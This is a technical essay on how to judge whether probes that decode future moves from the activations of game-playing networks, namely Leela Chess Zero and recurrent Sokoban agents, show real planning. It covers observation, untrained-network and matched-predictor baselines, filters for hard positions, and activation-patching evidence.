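With a limited probe family, a positive gain can mean either that the activations contain something B lacks or that the network has computed something from B that the probe couldn't compute itself. Suppose B is the raw picture of the maze, and a linear probe on it predicts only 55 per cent of the later moves because it can't follow a corridor around corners. The activations of an agent that traces corridors but hasn't yet chosen a way at any branch could raise the score to 90 per cent. The 35-point gain would show that the network has worked out something about its later moves, but not that it has chosen a route. If B included the moves open at the later step, the same agent's gain would be zero. B should therefore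 include the results of any simple calculation that the researcher wants to rule out as an explanation.

### What each baseline removes

The baselines in use differ in which explanation they address, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Baseline | What it accounts for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | What the same kind of probe can get from the visible position | Too weak when the probe is small |
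| Hand-made features | Shortcuts that the researcher has thought of | Misses all others |
| Trained predictor of matched size | What a large network can learn about the move from the position | May learn to plan or to imitate the agent |
| Untrained network | How the architecture alone mixes information | Has no learned features |
| Hard positions only | Moves that simple predictors get right | The remaining positions may be unusual |

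Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw observation to check whether the agent represents its future moves or the probes compute them. The baseline probes have the same form and window as the probes on the agent's activations. But a one-square probe on the observation receives only which of seven things is on that square, so it can make at most seven different predictions across the whole dataset, and in practice it almost always predicts NEVER. The activations at the same square can also reflect the neighbouring walls, the nearest box and the agent's position. Any network that spreads such ordinary facts about the board across squares will beat this baseline, whether or not it plans, so the comparison overstates the evidence for planning. Comparisons with wider windows are more informative because the baseline receives some of those facts directly.

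Baselines that use hand-made features can be stronger or weaker than those that use the raw observation, and some control for very little. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the token that a language model will produce k tokens later in ordinary text, and compared them with a unigram baseline, which uses only how common each token is. This baseline does not control for what the current words reveal about later ones, so beating it a few tokens ahead would be poor evidence of planning. Accuracy fell as k grew, and at eight tokens the probes' confidence band overlapped the baseline at every layer of all three models. Ma and Rui conclude that information about future tokens is not a general feature of the activations. However, the probes had only 1,000 training sequences, so the activations may have contained some of this information in a form the probes could not learn.

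For an agent, a reasonable set of hand-made baseline features would include the current and previous moves, the step number, the local walls and the direction of the goal. It should also include features that capture the agent's habits. For example, if the maze agent nearly always turns left at branches, a probe can predict the turn from the heading even if the agent has no plan, so the baseline needs the heading too.

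Researchers can test for shortcuts without listing them all by training a baseline network to predict the agent's future moves from the observation. The baseline should be about as large as the probe and the agent's layers up to the probed one combined. If it does badly while a small probe on the activations does well, the probe's success is unlikely to come from shortcuts that are easy to learn. If it does equally well, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may still be planning. Predicting which way an agent will turn may require finding the shortest route to the goal, so the baseline may have learned to plan too. It may also have learned to imitate the agent one step at a time, in effect running a copy of it.

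A matched predictor may also fail because it has too little training data. Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 250 million transitions (single steps in the environment), more than 2,000 times as many as they used to train their probes. A predictor trained on only the probes' data may not yet have learned how boxes and walls work in Sokoban. Plotting its score against the number of training examples would show whether it is still improving.

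An untrained network with the agent's architecture controls for the mixing of information between squares. Even random convolutions combine neighbouring squares, so a one-square probe on untrained activations receives information about a wider area than a one-square probe on the observation. This baseline does not control for anything the network learned, including simple features such as "dead end" or "box against a wall", so a trained network can beat an untrained copy without planning. Random weights can also scramble the input so badly that a probe recovers less from the activations than from the raw input, as seems to have happened with GPT-2 when Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset its parameters. It is therefore safest to report results for both the untrained network and the raw observation.

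### Testing only where simple predictors fail

The last baseline in the table changes the test set rather than the probe. In the maze, this means dropping the corridors and testing only at branches. Chess has no obvious list of branches, so Jenner and colleagues used a smaller, weaker version of Leela to find difficult positions. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and the smaller version did not.

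The filter removed many easy positions, but it also kept proportionally more sacrifices that the opponent then captures. This is the main reason the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones. Jenner and colleagues report stronger results on these same-square puzzles than on the rest. The filter also tests whether the weaker network solves the puzzle, but a puzzle that is hard because its first move is a surprising sacrifice may still have a third move that is easy to guess from the board. A more direct filter would keep the positions where a simple model trained to predict the third move gives uncertain predictions.

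It is better to select positions by the baseline predictor's uncertainty than by its mistakes. Suppose two observers see only the walls and toss separate coins to guess at branches. If a researcher keeps only the positions where the first observer was wrong, that observer scores zero by construction and the second scores 50 per cent, although neither knows more than the other. A probe on the activations could gain the same false advantage over the baseline. The researcher can avoid this by selecting positions where the baseline gives its best guess a probability below, say, 60 per cent, provided that the baseline is trained on other episodes.

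Researchers can also test positions where the agent does not choose the best move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied 8,648 puzzles in which one of Leela's intermediate layers favours the correct first move but the final output is a different move. Probes could still decode the third move of the correct line, so in these cases the decoded move belongs to the best continuation rather than to the game the network is about to play.

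The label for a future move can come from the puzzle's solution or from the agent's behaviour, and the two coincide when researchers keep only solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles where Leela gives each of the player's later correct moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves are on the board. The probe may therefore have decoded what Leela would do if it reached that position. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan also covers moves in hypothetical states. But a high probe score on solved puzzles cannot by itself establish that the network has chosen the line it represents.

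### Predicting agents that plan and agents that do not

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared how well internal information predicts the later moves of agents with and without planning. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million transitions each. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, using a learned model of the environment. MuZero searches the model with a hand-written algorithm, while Thinker learns how to use it. DRC, the recurrent design that Bush and colleagues later probed, has no such model, but it plays better with extra computation, so Chung and colleagues class it as implicitly planning. They class IMPALA, a convolutional network, as non-planning.

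A separate neural network, the predictor, had to predict the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The baseline predictor received the current state of the board and the agent's current action. The others also received part of the agent's inner state:

| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|
| MuZero | The sequence of moves its search visited most |
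| Thinker | All its simulated sequences and a summary of its search |
| DRC | Hidden activations at every internal step |
| IMPALA | Activations of the last convolutional layer |

The predictor was much larger than a typical probe, with a convolutional encoder and a three-layer transformer. Chung and colleagues trained it on between 1,000 and 50,000 transitions and tested it on 10,000 others. They trained three agents of each kind and three predictors for each agent.

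With 50,000 training transitions, the baseline, which used only the board and the current action, predicted all five of MuZero's next actions 40 per cent of the time. Adding MuZero's plan raised this to 87 per cent, and Thinker's plans brought a similar improvement. Sokoban has five possible actions (four moves and standing still), so a random guess would predict all five steps correctly about 0.03 per cent of the time. If the errors at each step were independent, the baseline's 40 per cent would correspond to about 83 per cent accuracy per step without access to the plan.

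MuZero's 47-point gain shows how much a plan can help a predictor that receives it as an explicit list of moves. The predictor could mostly copy the list, although MuZero searches again at every step and may choose different moves. The result is a poor guide to how much a probe should gain from activations, where any plan is encoded in an unknown way.

The hidden activations gave a moderate improvement over the baseline for both DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or that they may describe the current state in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw board. Under the second explanation, the network has made information about the position more usable, in Xu and colleagues' sense, without choosing any later moves. Chung and colleagues leave the question open because answering it would require studying the networks' internal circuits.

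The improvement for IMPALA is a problem for any argument that an agent plans just because probes do better on its activations than on the observation. If IMPALA doesn't plan, ordinary learned features can produce such a gain, and DRC's gain could have the same source. IMPALA may still plan a little, since Chung and colleagues classify agents by their design and behaviour, which doesn't rule out short internal plans. Either way, agents not known to plan can also show a moderate gain of this kind.

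A further baseline is a trained agent that plans badly or not at all. Unlike an untrained network, it has learned about boxes, walls and dead ends, so it controls for features that any competent player needs. The conditional gain should then be larger for a planning agent than for this baseline. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents play differently, and their moves may not be equally predictable from the board. Each agent therefore needs its own observation baseline, and the probe should receive similar amounts of data from each agent's layers. Chung and colleagues gave the predictor several sets of activations for DRC but only one layer for IMPALA.

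Chung and colleagues also had the predictor estimate whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. The plans of MuZero and Thinker improved these estimates, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not. Chung and colleagues suggest that these two agents ignore the blue square because it doesn't affect the reward. That explains why their activations might not mark the square, but the predictor also received the board, which showed where the square was. If it could have read a route from the activations, it could have used the board to tell whether the route crossed the square. The failure is only weak evidence against a route in DRC, because Bush and colleagues later used very small probes to decode one from a DRC agent trained ten times as long. A large predictor may need more than 50,000 examples to find information that a small probe can read directly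 when applied to the right square.

In a second experiment, Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps each in a learned model of Sokoban and gave the predictor the simulated moves instead of the agents' inner states. Its predictions were even better than those based on the explicit plans of MuZero and Thinker. This result illustrates the information bound. IMPALA's later moves follow from the board and its decision rule, so an accurate simulation predicts them almost perfectly even if the agent never represented any of them.

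The simulation has to be accurate, though. Chung and colleagues also tried a smaller model, an environment that replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with standing still, and one that displayed the agent up to a step away from its true position. Action predictions based on simulation generally worsened more than those based on the explicit plans. They attribute this to the simulated agent meeting boards unlike any it saw in training, which made it behave differently than it would in the real game. A matched predictor that has learned to imitate an agent may fail in the same way on unfamiliar levels. If its score dropped there, the probe on the activations would look better by comparison, even with no change in what the agent represents.

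## Chess: decoding a later move from Leela

Jenner and colleagues studied one chess network using a probe, an untrained-network baseline, a filter for hard positions and several interventions, so readers can compare what each contributes.

Leela Chess Zero is an engine in which a neural network suggests moves and a tree search explores them. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, without the search. It takes one position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass, so any lookahead must happen within that pass. The network has 109 million parameters. A slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess without search, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

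The network is a transformer whose sequence consists of the 64 squares of the board instead of words. Each square has its own 768 activations, which the 15 layers update in turn. Every layer has 24 attention heads that carry information between squares. The logit of a move depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square where it lands (the target). Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that Leela would also store information about later moves on the squares involved in them.

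Leela originally received the last eight positions as input. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to use only the current position, so they could edit that position without inventing a history for it. As a result, its activations can't contain information about later moves beyond what is already in the current position.

Each player's turn counts as one move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The probe's task is to find h4 before the knight moves.

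### How the filters limit static predictability

Jenner and colleagues used two networks to select their roughly 22,500 Lichess puzzles, in all of which the player has only one winning move at each turn. One was Leela itself, and the other was its weaker version, Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters:

| Moves | Network | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the player's moves | Little Demon 2 | At most 10% |
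| Each of the player's moves | Leela | At least 50% |
| The opponent's reply | Little Demon 2 | At least 50% |

They chose the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles and didn't tune them on any later result.

The first condition controls for static predictability. It removes puzzles where the third move is an obvious recapture or some other move that a weak network would find. Any simple features that Little Demon 2 relies on don't identify the third move in the remaining puzzles.

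The control covers only what Little Demon 2 can predict, and a somewhat larger network might find many of these moves without looking ahead. Little Demon 2 also learned to choose moves in ordinary games, while a probe trained on puzzles can learn patterns in puzzle solutions, for instance that the third move often lands near the enemy king. The filter also limits the probability of a move, whereas the probe predicts a square. Little Demon 2 could give the right move 10 per cent and moves by other pieces to the same square another 40, which would put 50 per cent on that square.

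Later papers describe the filter differently. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and Sandmann and colleagues both give the thresholds for Little Demon 2 as 5 and 70 per cent, but Sandmann and colleagues apply the 5 per cent threshold only to the first move. The exact percentages probably matter little, but the choice of moves matters a great deal, because if the filter covers only the first move, it does not remove puzzles with an easy third move, the move the probe has to predict.

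The other two conditions make the third move more predictable. If the opponent had no clear reply, the third move would depend on which reply they chose. Jenner and colleagues explain in the conference version of the paper that Leela has to solve the puzzle because there are many incorrect lines, and researchers wouldn't know which one to look for if it failed.

Together, these conditions mean that anyone with both networks can recover every label from the board in three steps. Leela's top choice is always the correct first move, Little Demon 2's top choice is always the reply, and Leela's top choice in the resulting position is always the third move. The probe tests whether the third move is already easy to decode from a single forward pass of Leela.

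### The bilinear probe

The probe receives the target square t₁ of the first move, which Leela's output reveals, and gives every square y a score as the target of the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y)ᵀ (V h_{t₁}) + c

The matrices U and V each reduce a square's 768 activations to 32 numbers, and the score is high if the two lists match. A softmax over the 64 scores gives the probabilities. If c is a single number, it has no effect because it adds the same amount to every score. A second probe of the same form then predicts the source square from the target.

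U and V have 32 × 768 weights each, or 49,152 in total. Jenner and colleagues trained the probe without regularization on 70 per cent of the puzzles, or about 15,750, so it has roughly three weights per training label. They report that other ranks work about equally well but don't give the scores, so it isn't clear whether a rank of 2 or 4 would have been enough.

The probe's form is better justified than most because Jenner and colleagues copied it from the way Leela's attention heads select which squares to read. Both the probe and the heads reduce each square to 32 numbers. An attention head in a later layer could therefore use the information that this probe can extract. Each score also depends on only two squares, so the probe can't determine whether a piece blocks the way to y, or whether an enemy piece guards y, unless Leela has already encoded this on one of the two squares.

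The probe's accuracy at predicting the move's target square mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92 per cent after layer 12. (The abstract describes this as predicting the move.) On a randomly initialized copy of Leela, the same kind of probe reaches 15 per cent. A random guess among 64 squares would be right 1.6 per cent of the time, so the probe gets useful information even from the untrained copy, presumably about where the pieces are.

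### Why 92 minus 15 is not a selectivity score

Jenner and colleagues compared two networks on the same labels, so their 77-point difference does not measure selectivity, which compares two sets of labels on the same activations. The table lists their two scores alongside the tests that would complete the evaluation, none of which the paper reports for this probe.

| Test | Activations | Labels | Accuracy |
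|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trained Leela | Real | 92% |
| Untrained-network baseline | Random copy | Real | 15% |
| Random-label control | Trained Leela | One random square per type | Not reported |
| Grouped shuffle | Trained Leela | Real, shuffled within groups | Not reported |
| Current-state baseline | None, board only | Real | Not reported |

Jenner and colleagues conclude from the baseline that the probe can't be "doing all the work", which seems right. If a bilinear probe could solve the puzzles from any rough mixture of board features, it would have done much better on the untrained copy. But because the untrained copy has no learned features, the comparison can't show whether the probe needs a representation of the third move or only ordinary chess knowledge, such as which squares are weak and which pieces are pinned. It also doesn't show how much the probe can memorise from the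 trained activations, where squares and pieces may be easier to recognise.

For a random-label control, the first move's target square would be a better type than the exact position because exact positions rarely recur. The researcher would assign a random square to each of the 64 possible targets and use it as the label for every puzzle whose first move lands on that target. Each type would have about 246 training puzzles on average.

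The probe could learn these labels despite its rank limit of 32. If the activations identify each square clearly, a rank of 2 is enough in principle. U can map the 64 squares to 64 directions on a circle, and V can map each first-move target to the direction of its label, so that the correct label scores highest. The control score would therefore measure how clearly Leela's activations identify squares and how readily the probe learns a fixed label for each one.

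Real puzzles contain regularities of this kind. In a well-known attack, a bishop captures the pawn on h7, the king recaptures, and a knight gives check on g5. A probe that had only learned that g5 often follows h7 would get such puzzles right. To measure the effect, a researcher could shuffle the real third-move targets among puzzles with the same first-move target, and perhaps the same moving piece. If the probe still scored 40 per cent, for example, up to 40 of its 92 points could come from these regularities.

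A good current-state baseline would be a network trained from scratch to predict the third move's target from the board and the first move. Running the same probe on the raw input would be too weak a test, because its input would be only the pieces on two squares. Lichess now offers more than four million puzzles, which would be enough data to train the network.

Little Demon 2 could also serve as a baseline. It has learned ordinary chess features, and because it is convolutional, it has separate activations for each square that the same kind of probe could read. But the comparison would need different puzzles, because Little Demon 2 gets the present ones wrong, which puts it at an unfair disadvantage.

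### What the interventions add

Jenner and colleagues also tested whether Leela uses the information on the third move's target square. For each puzzle, they created a corrupted position by making one small change, such as adding a pawn, that spoils the winning move. They chose changes that cut Leela's probability for that move to below 10 per cent but hardly affected Little Demon 2. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted position.

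In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent. This is a demanding comparison because it always uses the most influential of the other squares.

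The square where patching matters most changes with depth. In the knight puzzle, where the corruption is on h6, it is h6 in early layers, h4 in the middle and g6 at the end. One would expect this if Leela computes something about the rook move and then uses it to evaluate the knight move.

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, seems to carry much of this information. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights is the one from the first move's target square to the third move's target square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so Leela presumably has other routes for the information.

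These results go beyond the probe's because they show that Leela's choice of first move depends on the information stored on the third move's target square. They don't show that this information is the third move, since a patch replaces everything stored on the square. In the bishop attack, the activations on g5 might record only that no enemy piece guards it, and a network that recognised the attack as a familiar pattern instead of looking ahead would need that information too.

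A more specific intervention would be to edit only the part of the activations that the probe reads, so that the probe predicts a different third move, and check whether the probability Leela assigns to the first move changes accordingly. Jenner and colleagues did not do this, so their patching results do not show that Leela meets the causality condition in Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan.

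Another experiment tests more directly what Leela represents about the third move. Leela has many attention heads that follow the movement of a particular type of piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Jenner and colleagues cut the flow of information out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that moves there. In the rook example, this should stop Leela from computing what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with more than three moves. Cutting the flow in the heads for other pieces, or in the same heads at a random square, had little effect. The result is hard to explain if the target square stores only general facts about its safety, because those would matter whichever piece moved there.

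The effects were generally weaker in the 17 per cent of puzzles where the first two moves have different targets. In this group, zeroing the single attention weight even had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. A shared target also makes the probe's task easier, because the probe is given the first target and the second is the same. An overall accuracy of 92 per cent could combine, for example, 95 per cent on puzzles with a shared target and 77 per cent on the rest, so control results for this probe should be reported separately for the two groups.

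### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns

The LessWrong essay *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* argues that all this evidence also fits a network that has learned to recognise multi-move patterns, which include the condition that certain pieces can reach certain squares later. According to the essay, a true algorithm should generalise to unusual positions, whereas each pattern has to be learned separately from many examples.

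To test this, its author selected 1,895 chess problems by human composers, each with a single winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. The author reasoned that if Leela had found the checkmate, its value output, or estimated chance of winning, should have been high. For mating problems, that estimate averaged about 40 per cent when Leela chose the right first move and 30 per cent when it didn't. Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones.

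One of the chess paper's authors replied that these problems are so hard that Leela often gets the first move right by luck, which the filter with the weaker network was meant to prevent. Sandmann and colleagues' figures give this some support. On puzzles selected with a similar filter, Leela's average estimated chance of winning was 63.0 per cent when it solved the puzzle, and 21.6 per cent when an intermediate layer found the solution but the final output was a different move. This gap is much larger than the one on the composed problems, although the two groups of puzzles may differ in other ways.

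The disagreement is partly about what "look-ahead" means. The same author thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The essay accepts that look-ahead may occasionally help. A multi-move pattern that represents a later move and affects the current choice would also count as look-ahead in the sense used here. The probe can't settle how general the mechanism is, but training it on ordinary puzzles and testing it on composed problems would provide some evidence.

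### Up to seven moves ahead

Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Because Leela's treatment of a puzzle depends on its kind, Cruz sorted the puzzles by their sequence of target squares. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and the player's next move lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves have different targets.

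Sorting puzzles this way also helps control for static predictability. In a 122 puzzle, the third move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to, so a probe that can decode an obvious reply also gets the third move's square right. Cruz's main probe results come from 1123456 puzzles, where the third, fifth and seventh moves all land on new squares, so a probe can't find them this way.

In these puzzles, probe accuracy fell for moves further ahead. The only control for the probes was a randomly initialized network, and the probe for the seventh move was only slightly more accurate than one trained on that network. The low score may be partly due to a lack of data, since Cruz had about 2,200 seven-move puzzles in total.

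In 12345 puzzles, probes decoded both players' moves with high accuracy. The untrained network scored notably higher on the first two moves than on later ones, so each move needs its own baseline. The same gain over a single pooled baseline would mean different things for the second move and the fifth.

The opponent's moves, the second and fourth, can be decoded, but Leela makes no detectable direct use of them. Patching the target square of either move had no significant effect of its own in any group of puzzles. The second move may be easy to decode because the filter keeps only puzzles with a predictable reply. The filter doesn't require the fourth move to be predictable, and that move was harder to decode than the player's fifth. Cruz suggests instead that Leela represents the opponent's moves less directly and may use them in ways that patching misses.

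For the player's later moves, the effect of patching depended on the puzzle's pattern. Patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent has just captured the piece that made the third move. It had a moderate effect in 11234 puzzles and hardly any in 11233. Effects for the third move followed the same order, and those for the seventh roughly did. Cruz infers that Leela uses similar mechanisms at different distances, which would be more efficient than a separate set of patterns for each. Effects for the seventh move were small, so it seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Cruz says the results can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

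### Two lines at once

To study whether Leela compares several lines of play, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela assigns at least 30 per cent probability to each of two first moves and predicts the continuation of both lines with high confidence. Only 609 positions met all the conditions. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often raised the probability Leela assigned to the first move of the other line.

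This suggests that Leela represents a later move for both options, not just one. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one. If damage to one line lowers the probability of its first move, the other move will usually gain probability even if nothing in the network compares the two lines. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group that Cruz plots.

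The bilinear probe could be useful here because it takes the first move's target as an input. A researcher could leave the activations unchanged, give the probe each of the two first moves in turn, and check whether it predicts the matching third move each time. A probe that only picked out the most attractive square would predict the same square both times.

### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

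Sandmann and colleagues tested what Leela would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs moves. This is how they found the 8,648 puzzles they call forgotten, whose solutions Leela drops. In one, a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate on the next move had a probability of 57 per cent in the second-to-last layer, but a pawn move overtook it in the final output, at 36.1 per cent against 36.0.

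They then repeated the probe experiment on the forgotten puzzles, giving the probe the correct first move instead of the one Leela plays. The probe found the third move's target with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles that Leela solves. Their only baseline was again a randomly initialized network, and it also scored lower on the forgotten puzzles, so at least part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. The solved set is also almost three times as large, so if they trained a separate probe on each set, the one for forgotten puzzles had much less data.

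The 79 per cent result does not by itself show that Leela worked out the winning line and then abandoned it. A probe that relied on visible features of the board would also succeed here, because the board looks the same whatever Leela ends up playing. Without a current-state baseline, the result is therefore ambiguous, just as it is when Leela plays the winning line.

The interventions are more informative. Sandmann and colleagues tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. When they zeroed the single attention weight from Jenner and colleagues' study, the correct move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had this effect in 9.8 per cent, and zeroing only the largest of those did in 5.8 per cent. So in a sizeable minority of these puzzles, the provisional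 choice of the winning move depended on information from the third move's target square.

They attribute Leela's final switch away from the correct move to a learned preference for safe play. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3 per cent. When they shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

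A probe used to forecast Leela's play on these puzzles would be wrong even if it read the activations correctly. The decoded move belongs to a line that Leela represents, and representing it has raised the probability of the line's first move, but not enough for Leela to play it.

Sandmann and colleagues tested only for the correct continuation, which leaves open whether Leela also represents a continuation of the move it actually plays. A researcher could use the same probe to help test this by giving it the target of Leela's actual first move, letting the game continue from there, and comparing the probe's output with Leela's next move.

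## Sokoban: decoding routes from recurrent agents

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban. They compared their probe with one on the raw board, and edited the agent's activations along the directions their probe used. Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar experiments with a separately trained agent on harder levels, and found weaker effects. Jenner and colleagues made neither the raw-board comparison nor the edits in their chess work with Leela.

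### The game and the agent

In Bush and colleagues' version of Sokoban, the player moves around walls on an eight-by-eight grid and has to get four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck there, and the level becomes unsolvable. The player therefore has to consider the later consequences of a push before making it.

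Both groups used a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent, a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each of which updates three times before each move. Each round of updates is called a tick. In an update, a layer combines its stored activations with the board and the output of the layer below, using convolutions that cover a square and its eight neighbours. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so the network performs nine layer updates in sequence per move. The stored activations carry over to the next move.

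Each layer has a cell state, which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The agent has no built-in model of the game and learned only from rewards. After training, Bush and colleagues' agent solved 97.3 per cent of new levels from the easiest part of Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels. On harder levels, it solves more if it is made to stand still for the first few steps. This behaviour led researchers to suspect that agents of this type plan.

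### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues gave each square two future-move labels. The agent label is the direction from which the agent next enters the square, and the box label is the direction in which it next pushes a box off the square. A label is NEVER if its event does not happen before the episode ends.

Suppose the agent stands at the left end of a row of five squares, with a box in the middle and the target at the right end. It walks one step to the box and pushes it two squares to the right. If each direction is named after the agent's movement, the labels before the first step are:

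| | Agent | Empty | Box | Empty | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent label | NEVER | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT | NEVER |
| Box label | NEVER | NEVER | RIGHT | RIGHT | NEVER |

On a square that holds a box, the two labels always agree, because the agent can enter that square only by pushing the box off it.

### Probes on the activations and on the observation

The probes are linear and take as input the cell state after the last tick of a step, either at one square (160 weights) or in a three-by-three window around it (1,440 weights). The baseline is the same kind of probe applied to the observation, which encodes each square as one of seven things. The macro F1 scores below are averages of the per-class F1 scores that Bush and colleagues publish.

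| Label and layer | Squares read | Activations | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, layer 3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| | 9 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box, layer 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is hardly better than no baseline. Its precision and recall imply that about 80 per cent of the agent labels and 90 per cent of the box labels are NEVER, so a probe that always predicted NEVER would score 0.18 on the agent labels and 0.19 on the box labels. The baseline never predicts UP, DOWN or LEFT. When it predicts RIGHT, it is correct 27 per cent of the time for both labels. The identical figures suggest that it predicts RIGHT wherever a box is not yet on a target, since the two labels agree there. If so, it has learned that such a box must move, but not in which direction.

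With nine squares, the baseline's input includes the walls and boxes around a square, and its score doubles. The probes on the activations gain only 0.04 for the agent label and 0.01 for the box label, so their lead shrinks by roughly a third. Bush and colleagues also tried windows of five by five and seven by seven squares, which again helped the baseline much more than the probes on the activations, though they report those scores only in a chart. They conclude that the agent stores information about a square's future at that square. The small gains on the activations support this, but they don't show how much of the remaining lead comes from planning.

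The observation has only seven numbers per square, so the baseline probes are smaller:

| Window | Weights, activations | Weights, observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 160 | 35 |
| 3 × 3 | 1,440 | 315 |
| 5 × 5 | 4,000 | 875 |
| 7 × 7 | 7,840 | 1,715 |

However, the number of weights can't explain the gap. The nine-square baseline has almost twice as many weights as the one-square probe on the activations, yet it scores 0.46 on the agent label, compared with 0.85 for the probe.

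The difference in the probes' inputs matters more. After nine convolutions, the activations at one square can reflect the whole board, whereas the baseline can only add up separate facts about the squares in its window. The gap could therefore come partly from ordinary learned features, such as which squares are dead ends. Bush and colleagues report neither the conditional gain over such features nor a baseline with hidden layers.

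They don't report a control task with random labels either. The probe is unlikely to have memorised the labels, since it has only 160 weights and the test set contains new levels. Shuffling the labels among squares with the same surroundings would be more useful than random labels, because it would show how much of the 0.85 a probe could get from local patterns.

### Other labels, checkpoints and agents

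Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent next leaves a square. Along a route, the agent leaves one square in the same direction as it enters the next, so an observer who could predict the route from the board should do about equally well on both labels. One-square probes did moderately better on the entry label. This suggests that the scores depend on how the network stores the route as well as on how predictable the route is.

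They probed the agent after every million transitions during the first 50 million, but did not probe an untrained network. The scores rose early and were still somewhat below their final level by the end of that period, so the architecture alone does not produce the high scores. But the labels come from the agent's own play, which also changes during training. Early in training, the agent's moves may be hard to predict from any input, so low scores then don't necessarily mean that its activations lack a plan.

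A DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per step is a better comparison because all its layers belong to one trained network and share the same labels. One-square probes clearly beat the baseline only in layers 8 and 9 for the agent label and layers 6 to 8 for the box label. A small probe evidently cannot predict the route from the features in the lower layers. The upper layers could still contain more elaborate features that are not a plan.

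The same approach worked less well in Mini PacMan, a maze game in which ghosts chase the agent. Bush and colleagues found little evidence that a DRC agent trained on this game represented the original agent label. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. Probes predicted the directions much better with a three-by-three window, and they are unsure whether the agent represents these too. The agent may plan only a short way ahead in this game, or its distant moves may be hard to predict because they depend on what the ghosts do. The initial failure therefore doesn't show whether probes succeeded in Sokoban because the agent plans or because its moves are easier to predict in a static environment.

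### Fifteen more ticks on the same board

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. After each tick, they used the one-square probes to predict what the agent would do once it could move. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels, in all three layers.

Static predictability can't easily explain this improvement. A probe on the observation would receive the same board 15 times and make the same predictions each time. The labels also stay the same because the agent hasn't moved yet, so knowing how much time had passed wouldn't help a probe. The improvement must come from further computation in the network.

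Some of that computation may not be planning. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on activations from the last tick of each step in ordinary play, so the probes may be less suited to the first two ticks. Comparing ticks 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, the last of each step, is safer. The training episodes also lasted about 36 steps on average, so only about 3 per cent of the examples came from the first step, when the agent has only begun to fill its cell state. Part of the rise could come from activations gradually settling into the form the probes were trained on. Training a separate probe for each tick would test this.

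Bush and colleagues interpret the rising score as a sign that the plans improve, but an agent that slowly settled on a bad route would produce the same rise.

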